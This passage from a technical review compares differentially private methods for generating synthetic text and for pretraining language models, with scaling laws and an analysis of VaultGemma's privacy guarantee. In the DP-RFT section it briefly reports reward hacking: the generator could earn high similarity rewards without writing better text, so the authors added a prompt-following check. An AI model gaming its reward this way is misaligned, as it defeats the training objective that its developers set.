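1. A public embedding model turns each private text into a vector of length 1, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. A differentially private clustering algorithm groups the vectors and releases a noisy average, or centroid, for each group.
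3. The diffusion model writes new texts whose embeddings lie close to a centroid.

Only the second stage uses any privacy budget. PubMed has 75,316 abstracts, so each of 100 clusters holds about 750 on average. Adding one abstract changes the sum of its cluster's vectors by at most 1. If the sums used the whole budget at epsilon 1, the noise added to each sum, a vector of 768 numbers, would have a length of about 117. Dividing the sum by 750 to get the average reduces the noise to about 0.16, compared with a length of at most 1 for the average itself. The true noise is greater because finding the clusters also uses some of the budget.

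In the third stage, the software compares drafts with the centroid at every step. It samples 640 drafts and gives each a score:

$$S = \log p + 0.1\,H$$

Here p is the draft's probability under the model, and H is the number of positions where it differs from the most likely draft, which encourages variety. The software embeds the 32 drafts with the highest scores and picks the one nearest to the centroid, E*. It then tests every token by masking it and measuring how the distance changes:

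$$\Delta_i = \|E_{\text{without } i} - E^*\| - \|E_{\text{draft}} - E^*\|$$

A large value of Δ means token i brings the text closer to the target, so the software tries to keep it. Of the tokens it masks again, half have the lowest values of Δ and half are improbable. This steering suits diffusion because every step produces a full draft to compare with the target, whereas an autoregressive model fixes its first words before it generates the rest.

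The main test used epsilon 1, a delta of one in a million and 2,000 synthetic texts. All three methods used the same diffusion model. For PubMed, the score is next-token accuracy. The other dataset consists of peer reviews from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. For these, the score is the F1 of a classifier that predicts which of five ratings the reviewer gave.

| Dataset | Diffusion model | Private Evolution | DP-SGD with adapters | Guided diffusion |
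|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | LLaDA | 13.3% | 20.1% | 24.9% |
| ICLR reviews | Dream | 12.5% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| PubMed | LLaDA | 22.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| PubMed | Dream | 20.5% | 25.2% | 32.9% |

On PubMed, guided diffusion comes close to the 34.6% accuracy that BERT-small reaches when it trains on the real abstracts. The guidance has two parts, choosing between drafts and testing each token. With LLaDA, accuracy fell to 18.0% without the first and to 26.7% without the second. Guided diffusion took 2.7 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 12.2 hours for four rounds of Private Evolution.

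The reviews are a cleaner test because they appeared after the models' release, while the PubMed abstracts may have been in the pretraining data. On the reviews, guided diffusion beat DP-SGD by 4.7 points with LLaDA, which is not much more than the variation between runs, and did not beat it with Dream. The scores are also low, given that random guessing can reach 20%.

Increasing epsilon from 1 to 4 left accuracy on PubMed almost unchanged, so privacy noise isn't the method's limiting factor. Averaging hundreds of abstracts preserves their topic and style but not the findings of any one study, so the public model has to supply the details. The synthetic abstracts may be good enough to train a classifier, but a researcher couldn't use them to learn which treatments worked. The comparison lacks a control in which the same diffusion model writes abstracts without guidance from private data.

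### Embeddings that stay on people's phones

Guided diffusion assumes that one organisation holds all the private texts. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption with a system called Fre-E2T. Each user's device embeds its text, compresses the vector with a random projection and finds which grid cell the result falls into. Similar texts usually share a cell. A random sample of devices report their cells in encrypted form, and a server discards every cell with too few reports. Devices in the remaining cells add noise to their embeddings and split them between two servers, which can recover only the noisy total. A model called Vec2Text then converts each cell's average into text.

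Texts in the same cell are almost always close together, so swapping one for another barely changes the total. The noise therefore only has to mask a difference the width of a cell, and the analysis adds the small chance of an exception to delta. Discarding sparse cells also makes the output unlikely to resemble a rare text, which ordinary DP doesn't guarantee. Bao and colleagues report utility comparable to the best centralised method's on four benchmarks. The protection depends on the two servers not pooling what they receive.

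### Private Evolution for text

Aug-PE, the text version of Private Evolution that Chulin Xie and colleagues published in 2024, uses rounds of noisy voting like Tab-PE's. A language model writes the first candidates from a prompt, then varies them by rephrasing or filling in blanks. Each private text votes for the candidate with the nearest embedding. Aug-PE keeps the winning candidates alongside their variations, so a good text can remain through the final round.

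In Private Evolution, the privacy loss in each round comes from one noisy vote count, however large the language model is. To protect users instead of single texts, the software can scale down each user's votes so that together they count for no more than one vote. The developer needs only the model's output, so a closed commercial model will work. Ponomareva and colleagues consider Private Evolution the only one of the main methods that can work with fewer than 1,000 private texts.

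In results that Pang and colleagues cite, Aug-PE reached 27.9% on PubMed at epsilon 1 and only 28.6% with no noise, so the candidates are the main limit. A developer who can't read the private texts has to guess which prompts would produce similar ones. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the published prompts rely on detailed knowledge of the data, such as the categories of Yelp reviews.

### DP-RFT: training on noisy rewards

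DP-RFT, the method by Xu and colleagues, uses private feedback to train the generator instead of only selecting from its output. The generator, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, writes a batch of texts from public keywords. The software compares each synthetic text d with all n private texts and calculates a reward:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\big(\text{sim}(d, x_i),\, c\big) + \text{noise}\right)$$

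Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings and c is a cap. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then makes texts with high rewards more likely. The private texts never enter the language model, which matters when their owner forbids this.

One private text can add up to c to the total similarity for each of the s texts in a batch, so the noise has a standard deviation of c√s times the noise multiplier. For PubMed at epsilon 1, training took 100 steps with a multiplier of 41.9, which gives the same privacy as one step with a multiplier of 4.2. The published procedure caps similarities at c but sets no lower limit, so the privacy guarantee depends on no similarity falling below −c.

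DP-RFT's reward contains little information about variety. If no similarity reaches the cap, averaging a text's cosine similarity to every private text gives the same number as comparing that text once with the average private embedding. DP-RFT then has a single target, unlike guided diffusion, which has many. This fits the results on chatbot conversations, where Aug-PE matched the overall distribution better, although DP-RFT's texts were closer to individual private texts.

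The model can also score well without writing better text. Xu and colleagues therefore set the reward to zero when a text does not follow its prompt, as judged by GPT-4o and a length check. In a test without noise, removing this rule raised similarity to the private texts but lowered GPT-2's next-token accuracy from 38.3% to 36.9%.

At epsilon 1, GPT-2 reached 36.8% on PubMed when trained on texts from DP-RFT, 34.6% on texts from Aug-PE, and 33.0% on texts from the generator before private training. On BBC news, DP-RFT beat the generator without private training by only 0.4 points. Training the generator for chatbot conversations took 40 GPU-hours, and it could then write 2,000 texts in about one GPU-hour. Aug-PE needed about 100 GPU-hours to produce one set of 2,000.

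### Private prediction

Private prediction applies differential privacy each time it chooses a token. The software puts different private texts into many prompts, each asking for a similar text. The model scores the possible next tokens for each prompt, and the software combines these scores and privately picks one token. It then adds that token to all the prompts and repeats the process.

Suppose the software limits every score to between −10 and 10 and averages the scores over 250 prompts, each with one private text. A private text can then shift an average by at most 10/250 = 0.04. Sampling a token from the averaged scores is a private choice of the kind that AIM makes between marginals. With a limit of c and s prompts, it costs

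$$\rho = \frac{c^2}{2s^2}$$

which is 0.0008 per token here. A text of 200 tokens costs 0.16, or an epsilon of about 2.9 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. At epsilon 10, the 250 private texts can produce nine or ten synthetic ones. A collection of 1,000 texts can be divided into four such batches, and each batch can use the full budget because no text belongs to two of them. That gives just under 40 synthetic texts.

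Ponomareva and colleagues put the actual yield at about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each from 1,000 private texts at epsilon 10. In the example, processing all 1,000 private texts in one batch would quadruple the yield, but the model would have to process 1,000 prompts for each generated token instead of 250.

Some versions also use a model that hasn't seen the private texts. If its prediction is similar to the one based on the private texts, as it often is for grammatical words, the software uses the public prediction and saves most of the privacy budget. Other versions report an epsilon that depends on how closely the predictions from the private prompts agreed. These values can be very low, such as 0.147 in one case, but they don't hold for every possible dataset.

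### Rewriting private texts one by one

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes RPSG, a system that starts from individual private texts, or seeds. RPSG masks details such as phone numbers and has a summarisation model write several abstracts of each seed. It adds noise to the abstracts' similarity scores, picks the abstract with the highest noisy score and has a language model write variations on it. It then filters out texts that are too similar to the seeds or too predictable.

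Differential privacy covers only the choice between the abstracts. If every abstract of a patient's post mentions the same rare disease, any choice reveals it, however much noise is added to the scores. The finished texts therefore have no valid epsilon. Membership attacks on them mostly performed close to random guessing, which is encouraging but doesn't replace a guarantee.

With GPT-4o-mini and no noise, BERT-small trained on RPSG's texts reached 32.8% accuracy on Reddit posts about financial hardship, compared with 19.9% when trained on Aug-PE's. But at epsilons from 1 to 4, Aug-PE's texts led to higher accuracy with both GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. Aug-PE's epsilon also covers its entire output, so there is little reason to choose RPSG when a formal guarantee matters.

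### Were the baselines well tuned?

Several of the fine-tuning baselines were probably too weak. In the main comparison, guided diffusion beats DP-SGD by more than 7 points on PubMed. But Pang and colleagues also list an earlier result in which GPT-2 Large, with fewer than a billion parameters, reached 31.1% after DP-SGD fine-tuning at the same epsilon. That reduces the lead to 1.6 points. Their Llama 3 8B baseline scored 24.9% at epsilon 1, 24.7% at 2 and 24.4% at 4. The lower noise at higher epsilon should have helped, so the problem was more likely the baseline's settings or adapters than the privacy constraint.

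Private Evolution also did worse in the main test, at 20% to 22%, than with its usual generator, at 27.9%. Using the same diffusion model for every method isolates the effect of the method, but it may handicap Private Evolution, which needs a model good at rewriting.

Ma and Rajtmajer's fine-tuning baseline has a clearer problem. Its accuracy was about 5% at epsilons of 1, 2 and 4, although the same approach with GPT-2 scored 24.4% without noise. A large drop in accuracy is plausible because their Reddit collection has only 8,948 training posts, but the lack of improvement when epsilon quadrupled suggests that training failed.

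The private datasets in Xu and colleagues' main test were also too small for DP-SGD to do well. BERT-small improved when they fine-tuned it on the full datasets. DP-RFT still did better with BERT-small at small epsilons and on the transcripts, where no more data was available.

Results from different papers can't be compared directly because their test set-ups differ. BERT-small scored 20.8% on PubMed after ordinary training on 2,000 real abstracts in Xu and colleagues' set-up, but 32.7% with 2,000 synthetic abstracts in Pang and colleagues' set-up.

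### When fine-tuning still wins

The next table combines advice from Ponomareva et al. with measurements from Pang et al. and Xu et al. The computing times come from different models and text lengths, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Private texts | Computation | Synthetic text available | Reusable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD fine-tuning | Over 10,000 | Costly training, cheap writing | Unlimited | Yes |
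| Guided diffusion | Tested on 75,316 | 22 GPU-hours per 2,000 texts | Unlimited | No, but the centroids can be reused |
| Private Evolution | Can be under 1,000 | About 100 GPU-hours per 2,000 texts | Up to the size of the private dataset | No |
| DP-RFT | Tested on as few as 700 | 40 GPU-hours, then 1 per 2,000 texts | Unlimited | Yes |
| Private prediction | About 40 per synthetic text at epsilon 10 | Many prompts for every token | Very little | No |

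Fine-tuning is still the best choice when the collection is large, epsilon is fairly high, and the developer has access to the model's weights. It may also be best when the goal is a predictive model rather than a dataset to share. On all four datasets and at every epsilon, GPT-2 predicted real text better after training directly on private texts with DP-SGD than after training on DP-RFT's output. At epsilon 1, the gap ranged from 2 points on chatbot conversations to almost 9 on meeting transcripts.

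If a developer has a few hundred texts or needs an epsilon below 1, Private Evolution is the safer choice, or DP-RFT if they can train a model and want to keep it. Guided diffusion is promising for large collections on familiar subjects, though its tests used passages of at most 448 tokens. Private prediction suits quick experiments that need only a few short examples.

Fine-tuning has an advantage when the private text is unlike the public model's pretraining data, because Private Evolution and guided diffusion can only select or steer what the model can already write. For example, if the pretraining data contained no legal language, voting among the model's attempts at a contract won't produce a good one, but fine-tuning on the private contracts can teach the model to write them.

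## How do compute, data and privacy trade off in private pretraining?

The text methods so far all rely on a model pretrained on public text without privacy. Private pretraining instead applies DP-SGD starting from random weights, so the guarantee also covers the pretraining text. It needs far more computation than ordinary pretraining, and the best model for a given amount of computation is much smaller than it would be without privacy. Extra computation stops helping beyond a point that depends on epsilon and on how many people contributed data.

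### Private BERT

*Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (Anil, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) pretrained BERT-Large, a transformer with 340 million parameters that learns to fill in masked words. The training data was 346 million pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and books. At epsilon 5.36, the model predicted 60.5% of masked words correctly, compared with about 70% for BERT without privacy.

Batch size mattered more than epsilon. With 20,000 steps and batches of about 33,000 examples, the best accuracy was 38.5%. Batches of 2.1 million raised it to 60.5% at the same epsilon. Raising epsilon from 1.08 to 10.6 at a batch size of about 66,000 improved accuracy only from 33.2% to 42.9%. But the large-batch private run processed about 42 billion examples, roughly 90 times as many as ordinary training needed to reach 70% accuracy.

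Anil and colleagues also found that privacy noise slows learning indirectly, by making the weights grow over time. BERT rescales the output of many of its layers, so doubling a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. As the weights grow, the gradients shrink until the model barely learns. They countered this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero at every step. They chose this and other settings in 30 trials on the private data, and the reported epsilon doesn't include those trials.

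### Separating training from accounting

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) derived a well-known law for ordinary language models and recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. A scaling law for private training also has to account for epsilon and the number of people in the data, and training a model for every combination would take too much compute.

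McKenna and colleagues avoided this by calculating epsilon afterwards. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, always in batches of 1,024 sequences. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, from 1/64 down to about 1/8,000,000, and also trained without noise. They then smoothed the measured losses and interpolated between them to predict loss from model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.

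Many of these training runs provided no useful privacy. When the ratio of noise multiplier to batch size is one in a million, a batch of 1,024 has a noise multiplier of about 0.001. A batch of a million sequences with a multiplier of 1 has the same ratio, so the researchers assumed that training with it would work about equally well. To predict the loss of a planned run, they used a privacy accountant to find the multiplier required for its epsilon, divided that multiplier by the planned batch size, and looked up the loss at the resulting ratio.

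They estimated the computation for each run, in arithmetic operations, as

$$C = 6\,M\,B\,S\,T$$

where M is the number of parameters, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of steps. For a fixed C, they could then compare every combination of model size, batch size and steps without training anything further.

### Smaller models and much more text

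With data from 100 million people and 10²² operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ for ordinary training. Under the formula for C, making the model ten times larger leaves only a tenth as much computation for batches and steps, and private training needs large batches to keep the noise down. At epsilons from 1 to 10, good configurations typically use 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter.

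A poor choice of model and batch size can waste most of the computation. For 10 million people and 10¹⁹ operations, McKenna and colleagues tested BERT-Large with batches of 1,295, which is close to what ordinary scaling laws recommend. Its predicted performance was very poor for most values of epsilon. Smaller models with larger batches did better, and a well-chosen configuration matched the best of three baselines with a fifth of the computation. Many combinations come within 1% of the lowest loss, and a developer would usually prefer the one with the smallest model, since it takes less computation to run.

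The ordinary scaling law returns only slowly as the privacy guarantee weakens. Even at epsilon 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaves more like it does at epsilon 1 than without privacy. One reason is that the noise shrinks more slowly than epsilon grows. For full-batch training with a delta of 10⁻⁸, raising epsilon from 1 to 1,000 reduces the required noise by a factor of only about 240, based on the conversion from ρ given earlier.

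The next table shows roughly where extra computation stops lowering the predicted loss, and the best configuration at that point.

| People | Epsilon | Operations | Loss | Parameters | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.89 | 4.6 million | 8,200 |
| 1 million | 16 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.61 | 17 million | 46,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 78,000 |
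| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 70 million | 740,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.32 | 330 million | 1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.36 | 330 million | 880,000 |

A loss of 3.73 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 2.4%. The probability is 10% at a loss of 2.26 and 26% at 1.36. Training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss almost as much as multiplying epsilon by 16, so a developer who can collect more data can improve the model without weakening the privacy guarantee.

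The exact points where more computation stops helping are uncertain. For 100 million people at epsilon 1, McKenna and colleagues also write that gains stop at or somewhat above around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. That is up to 50 times less computation than the table gives for a model of nearly the same size. The loss probably falls so slowly in this range that the stopping point depends on how small a gain still counts.

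### Why one budget alone isn't enough

The computation, the data and epsilon all affect the noise-batch ratio, but each does so only within limits set by the other two.

More computation allows larger batches, but as in private fine-tuning, these lower the ratio only up to a point. A larger batch is more likely to include any given person, and eventually the multiplier has to grow as fast as the batch. For N people and T steps, this happens at a batch size that grows roughly in line with

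$$N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$$

With 100 million people, an epsilon of 4 and 49,000 steps, the expression gives a batch size of about 900,000. The best batch size McKenna and colleagues found for this case was 880,000.

More people in the dataset or a larger epsilon allows a smaller noise multiplier at the same batch size. These gains also diminish. Once the noise is low, a single appearance in a batch can reveal that a person's data was in the training set, so the multiplier can't fall much further even if such appearances are rare.

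VaultGemma, Google's privately pretrained model with a billion parameters, was limited by compute much more than by data or privacy budget. According to *VaultGemma*, training took 100,000 steps at epsilon 2, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. The data held 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences. By a rough calculation from these settings, doubling the data would have lowered the noise-batch ratio by about 6%, doubling epsilon by about 14%, and doubling the batch size, and with it the compute, by about 47%.

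### What a billion parameters would take

McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and about 10²³ operations. That is enough computation to process about 33 billion sequences of 512 tokens, for example in 33,000 batches of a million. Each person would contribute to about 33 batches on average, and the model would train on about 17,000 tokens per parameter. They estimate that, without privacy, a similar amount of computation could train a model of about 20 billion parameters on 2 billion examples.

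This example doesn't quite match the study's detailed results, in which the best model for a billion people has 330 million parameters at every epsilon from 1 to 64. The true optimum may lie outside the range that could be measured reliably, since the best configurations for a billion people all use around 100,000 steps, close to the longest runs in the study. A model with a billion parameters may also perform almost as well as the optimal one. The example is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

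### Do the assumptions hold?

The method depends on the noise-batch ratio predicting how well a model learns at any batch size. McKenna and colleagues tested this assumption with batches of 128 to 8,192 sequences and found that it held only in part. With very little noise, larger batches gave a slightly lower loss, as expected. With more noise, smaller batches gave a lower loss at the same ratio. In one test, the smallest BERT model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192.

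The researchers ruled out a poorly chosen learning rate and overfitting as causes, and saw the same pattern in a separate program that trained a decoder-only transformer. They have no good explanation for it. The differences between batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were small, but the recommended batches are often hundreds of times larger than the 1,024 used in the main experiments, so the predicted losses may be somewhat too low.

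The assumption that text isn't repeated could matter more. In the experiments, the models trained on each sequence at most once. But the recommended run for 100 million people at epsilon 1 processes nearly 13 billion sequences, or about 128 per person. If each person contributed only one sequence, the model would train on it about 128 times and would probably learn less from the repeats than from new text. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions fit best when the guarantee protects a whole person and each person has an endless supply of text. They also mention the option of rewriting each sequence in several ways.

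Another limitation is that the study used BERT, which fills in masked words and isn't designed to write text from left to right. The study also used only one collection of text and one sequence length.

The scaling law also doesn't account for differences in privacy between runs with the same epsilon and delta. Such runs can differ in how much they reveal, because a single pair of numbers doesn't describe the whole guarantee. At epsilon 8, McKenna and colleagues found that some batch sizes gave almost the same predicted loss but left the model considerably more vulnerable to membership inference. They recommend reporting this extra vulnerability along with epsilon.

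### The refit for VaultGemma

The VaultGemma team kept the basic method but changed how they estimated the losses.

- They trained each combination of model size and noise-batch ratio with seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the final losses. Its lowest point gave an estimate of the best learning rate. The earlier study had simply compared three fixed rates.
- They trained five separate models for different numbers of steps, instead of reading the losses from the middle of one long run. A long run lowers its learning rate slowly, so its loss at an early step is higher than that of a short run that ends there.
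- They fitted a curve to the five final losses and used it to fill in a dense grid of predictions:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{T^{\alpha}}$$

Here T is the number of steps, and E, A and α are fitted constants. McKenna and colleagues had used the same curve only to extend their runs beyond 128,000 steps.

The refitted law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. This is good evidence that the approach also works for decoder-only models and very large batches, although it comes from only one run. The close prediction doesn't show that VaultGemma's configuration was the best one, since many configurations have losses within 1% of each other. It also hardly tests the assumption about repeated text, because VaultGemma saw each sequence only about four times.

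The law also influenced the model's design. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make larger batches feasible. By the formula for C, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations and used about 53,000 tokens per parameter. The model performs about as well on standard tests as GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Starting with public data

Public pretraining followed by private pretraining is a compromise between a fully private model and ordinary fine-tuning. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, explain why even a short public stage can help. They estimate the greatest improvement in loss that a DP-SGD step can achieve for each example it processes:

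$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\|G\|^4}{B\,G^\top H G + \operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma) + s^2\operatorname{tr}(H)/(Bc^2)}$$

G is the true gradient, H describes the curvature of the loss, and Σ describes how much the gradients vary between examples. B is the batch size, s the noise multiplier and c the average factor by which clipping shrinks a gradient. Only the last term in the denominator comes from the privacy noise. It contains tr(H), the curvature summed over all directions, because the noise pushes the weights in every direction and raises the loss most in those where it curves upwards steeply.

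In a test on photographs, the total curvature rose within the first five passes over the data and stayed high until about the fortieth. During fine-tuning, it fell quickly. A stage of training on public data can therefore take the model through the period when noise does the most damage. A batch can also be too large, because the first term in the formula's denominator grows with B, so each example contributes less.

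Bu and colleagues pretrained a vision model on 1.3 million public images, then continued privately on 11 million others. At epsilon 8, it classified 41.5% of images correctly in a task with about 11,000 classes, compared with about 47% for the best models trained without privacy. After they fine-tuned it without privacy on ten examples per class of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, it reached 65%, compared with 47% for the model from the public stage alone. Some of that gain may come from the labels, which only the private stage used. Their evidence for text is limited to a test with the small version of GPT-2 on computer code.

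*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) constructs a loss function for which private training can't succeed without public pretraining. This doesn't mean language models need public pretraining, and VaultGemma learned a good deal without it.

The choice of public data also matters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) presents a differentially private way to choose the mixture of public datasets.

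1. They train a small model on each public source.
2. They combine the models' predictions with adjustable weights, and use DP-SGD on part of the private data to find the weights that predict it best.
3. They pretrain a new model on the public sources in those proportions.
4. They fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

Step 2 loses little accuracy because it learns only one number per source, while a language model has millions of parameters. Steps 2 and 4 use different people's data, so the overall epsilon is the larger of their two epsilons, not the sum. With a 355-million-parameter model and a guarantee that covers all of a user's emails, the method lowered perplexity on the Enron emails by up to 16% compared with the baseline mixtures. The method improves private fine-tuning, not private pretraining, and there is less evidence on how to choose better private data for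 pretraining.

### Correlated noise could save computation

The scaling laws assume that each step adds independent noise. Correlated noise, which partly cancels over time, could change them. *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (McKenna, 2024) studies a version with *b* bands, in which the noise at each step depends on the noise of *b* − 1 earlier steps, so one band is ordinary DP-SGD.

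In a run of 16,384 steps and eight passes over the data, the error in the running total of the gradients with correlated noise was about half that of the best alternative at epsilon 1, and 19% lower at epsilon 8. At epsilon 1, this error was less than 18% above that of full-batch DP-SGD. Ordinary DP-SGD needed about 32 passes to come close to the full-batch result. Correlated noise therefore seems to reduce the computation needed to approach the full-batch result more than it changes that result.

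McKenna gives a rule of thumb for the best number of bands, ε√T/k, where k is the number of passes. For 100 million people at epsilon 1, the scaling laws recommend a run with 128 passes, for which the rule gives about two bands, making it nearly DP-SGD. For VaultGemma's four passes, the rule gives about 150 bands. These would need roughly 600 gigabytes of extra memory, or only 0.3 gigabytes for each of the 2,048 chips that trained the model.

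These savings may not fully carry over to language models. In tests on a BERT model of 4 million parameters with an adaptive optimiser, which language models normally use, lower error in the running total didn't always mean better learning. At equal error, fewer bands worked better. The newer *DP-λCGD* uses only two bands and gives better results than DP-SGD with about the same memory. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) adapts the noise to a changing learning rate, and notes that Google already uses correlated noise to train language models that run on phones.

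### Could a larger model work?

No published private pretraining run appears to have exceeded a billion parameters. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first language model of that size trained privately from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

The scaling laws suggest that a larger model is possible with the same data. Larger batches would stop helping VaultGemma at around 57 million sequences, more than 100 times the batch size it used, according to the expression N√(ε/T). If a model with 10 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens per parameter as VaultGemma, training it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 100 times VaultGemma's computation. At 100,000 steps, that would mean batches of about 5 million sequences, well below the limit.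 These estimates are only a rough guide because a model of that size is far larger than those in the experiments.

Larger models also pose an engineering problem. Each chip could hold a complete copy of VaultGemma, which made it easy to compute and clip separate gradients. A much larger model would have to be split across chips, and McKenna and colleagues say that efficient clipping in that setting needs more study.

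Protecting each person instead of each sequence would probably make the best model much smaller. VaultGemma protects single sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* says that protecting users would be better where the data shows who wrote what. Suppose each person had written 100 of the 13 billion sequences. The existing guarantee would then protect each person only at an epsilon of about 200. To reach epsilon 2 per person, the developer would have to treat the dataset as 130 million people instead of 13 billion sequences, and larger batches would stop helping at about 570,000 people. For 100 million people, McKenna and colleagues put the best model at 130 million parameters for epsilon 1 and 330 million for epsilon 4, so even a billion parameters would probably be too many at epsilon 2.

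## What did VaultGemma achieve, and what does its guarantee leave exposed?

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, learned usable general English under differential privacy, starting from random weights. It performs about as well on standard tests as GPT-2 1.5B, a non-private model from 2019, and Google found no memorised text in it. But its guarantee applies to each 1,024-token training sequence individually, so text that recurs in the training data has weaker protection. Data that a developer later adds in fine-tuning has no protection.

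### The training run

VaultGemma is a decoder-only transformer with a billion parameters in 26 layers, built much like Google's non-private Gemma 2. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma*, it trained on the same dataset as the largest Gemma 2 model, 13 trillion tokens of mainly English web pages, code and science articles. Google used the private scaling laws to choose the settings. Training took 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each:

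$$100{,}000 \times 517{,}989 \times 1{,}024 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{13}$$

VaultGemma's training processed 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

In each step, each of the 2,048 TPU chips processed 64 successive groups of four sequences, so a batch had room for 524,288 sequences, about 1% more than the expected number.

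VaultGemma was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614. Because the model has a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 19,400 times as long as the clipping limit, but dividing by the batch size reduces it to about 0.04 times the limit in the average gradient. The reported guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 at a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee depends heavily on random sampling. Each sequence appears in about four batches, and if an attacker knew which four, the exact Gaussian formula would give an epsilon of about 25.

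Practitioners normally keep delta below one over the number of sequences (about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ here), but VaultGemma's is slightly above it. This isn't alarming with Gaussian noise, because the same run could have been reported with a smaller delta and a somewhat larger epsilon. The guarantee also doesn't cover the tokenizer, which Google took from its earlier models and built without differential privacy. The tokenizer probably leaks little, since a string generally has to be common to enter the vocabulary.

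### Does it match models from five years earlier?

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* describes the model as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier, based on a comparison with GPT-2. The table gives scores in percent, along with the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Task | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall a fact | About 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |
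| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| PIQA | Pick the method that works | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SocialIQA | Interpret a social situation | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder science questions | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |

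The claim is fair as a rough average. VaultGemma recalls more facts than GPT-2, ties with it on two tests and is clearly worse at HellaSwag. The tie on BoolQ means little, because always answering yes would also score about 62%. GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge may be a mistake, since it is higher than Gemma 3's even though Gemma 3 leads by 20 points on the easier questions. There is also some doubt about the test conditions, because the technical report lists HellaSwag as a test without worked examples in the prompt, while Google's model card lists ten.

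Ramesh and colleagues independently compared VaultGemma with other models in their article-writing test. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, against 27.7% of GPT-2 XL's. VaultGemma had a large advantage there, because most of those topics did not exist when GPT-2's training data ended. On science articles created after 2020, which were probably in VaultGemma's training data and not in GPT-2's, the two models scored about the same, at 39.5% and 39.1%. On older Wikipedia articles, VaultGemma scored 22.0% and GPT-2 XL 17.6%. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has more parameters, scored 28.7%.

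Comparing models of similar size hides most of the performance lost to privacy. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, VaultGemma's 3 × 10²³ operations could have trained a non-private model of about 50 billion parameters. However, part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe.

### What one sequence covers

Before training, Google's software split long documents into several sequences and combined short ones into one. A sequence might therefore contain forum posts by three different people, or a tenth of one person's memoir. The guarantee limits what the model can reveal about any single sequence.

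The guarantee strongly protects a detail that occurs in only one sequence against extraction. With an epsilon of 2, training on that sequence can multiply the probability of any output by at most e², or about 7.4, plus delta. If a model trained without the sequence would complete a prompt with a certain phone number once in a million tries, a model trained with it would do so at most about 7.4 times in a million. The same epsilon protects less well against membership inference, where an attacker's confidence can still rise from 50% to 88%.

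According to Google's announcement, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. The guarantee does not distinguish between repeated public information, such as the capital of France, and repeated private information, such as someone's home address.

### Repeated sequences and group privacy

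Google built the training data by sampling documents from many sources, giving some sources more weight than others. For most sources, it sampled each document fewer than three times, but it could sample the same document up to seven times. The privacy accounting treats repeated sequences as separate records, so epsilon accounts for the four passes over the data but not for these extra copies.

Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records at once. Let D contain two copies of a sequence, D₁ one copy and D₂ none. Applying the definition of differential privacy twice gives

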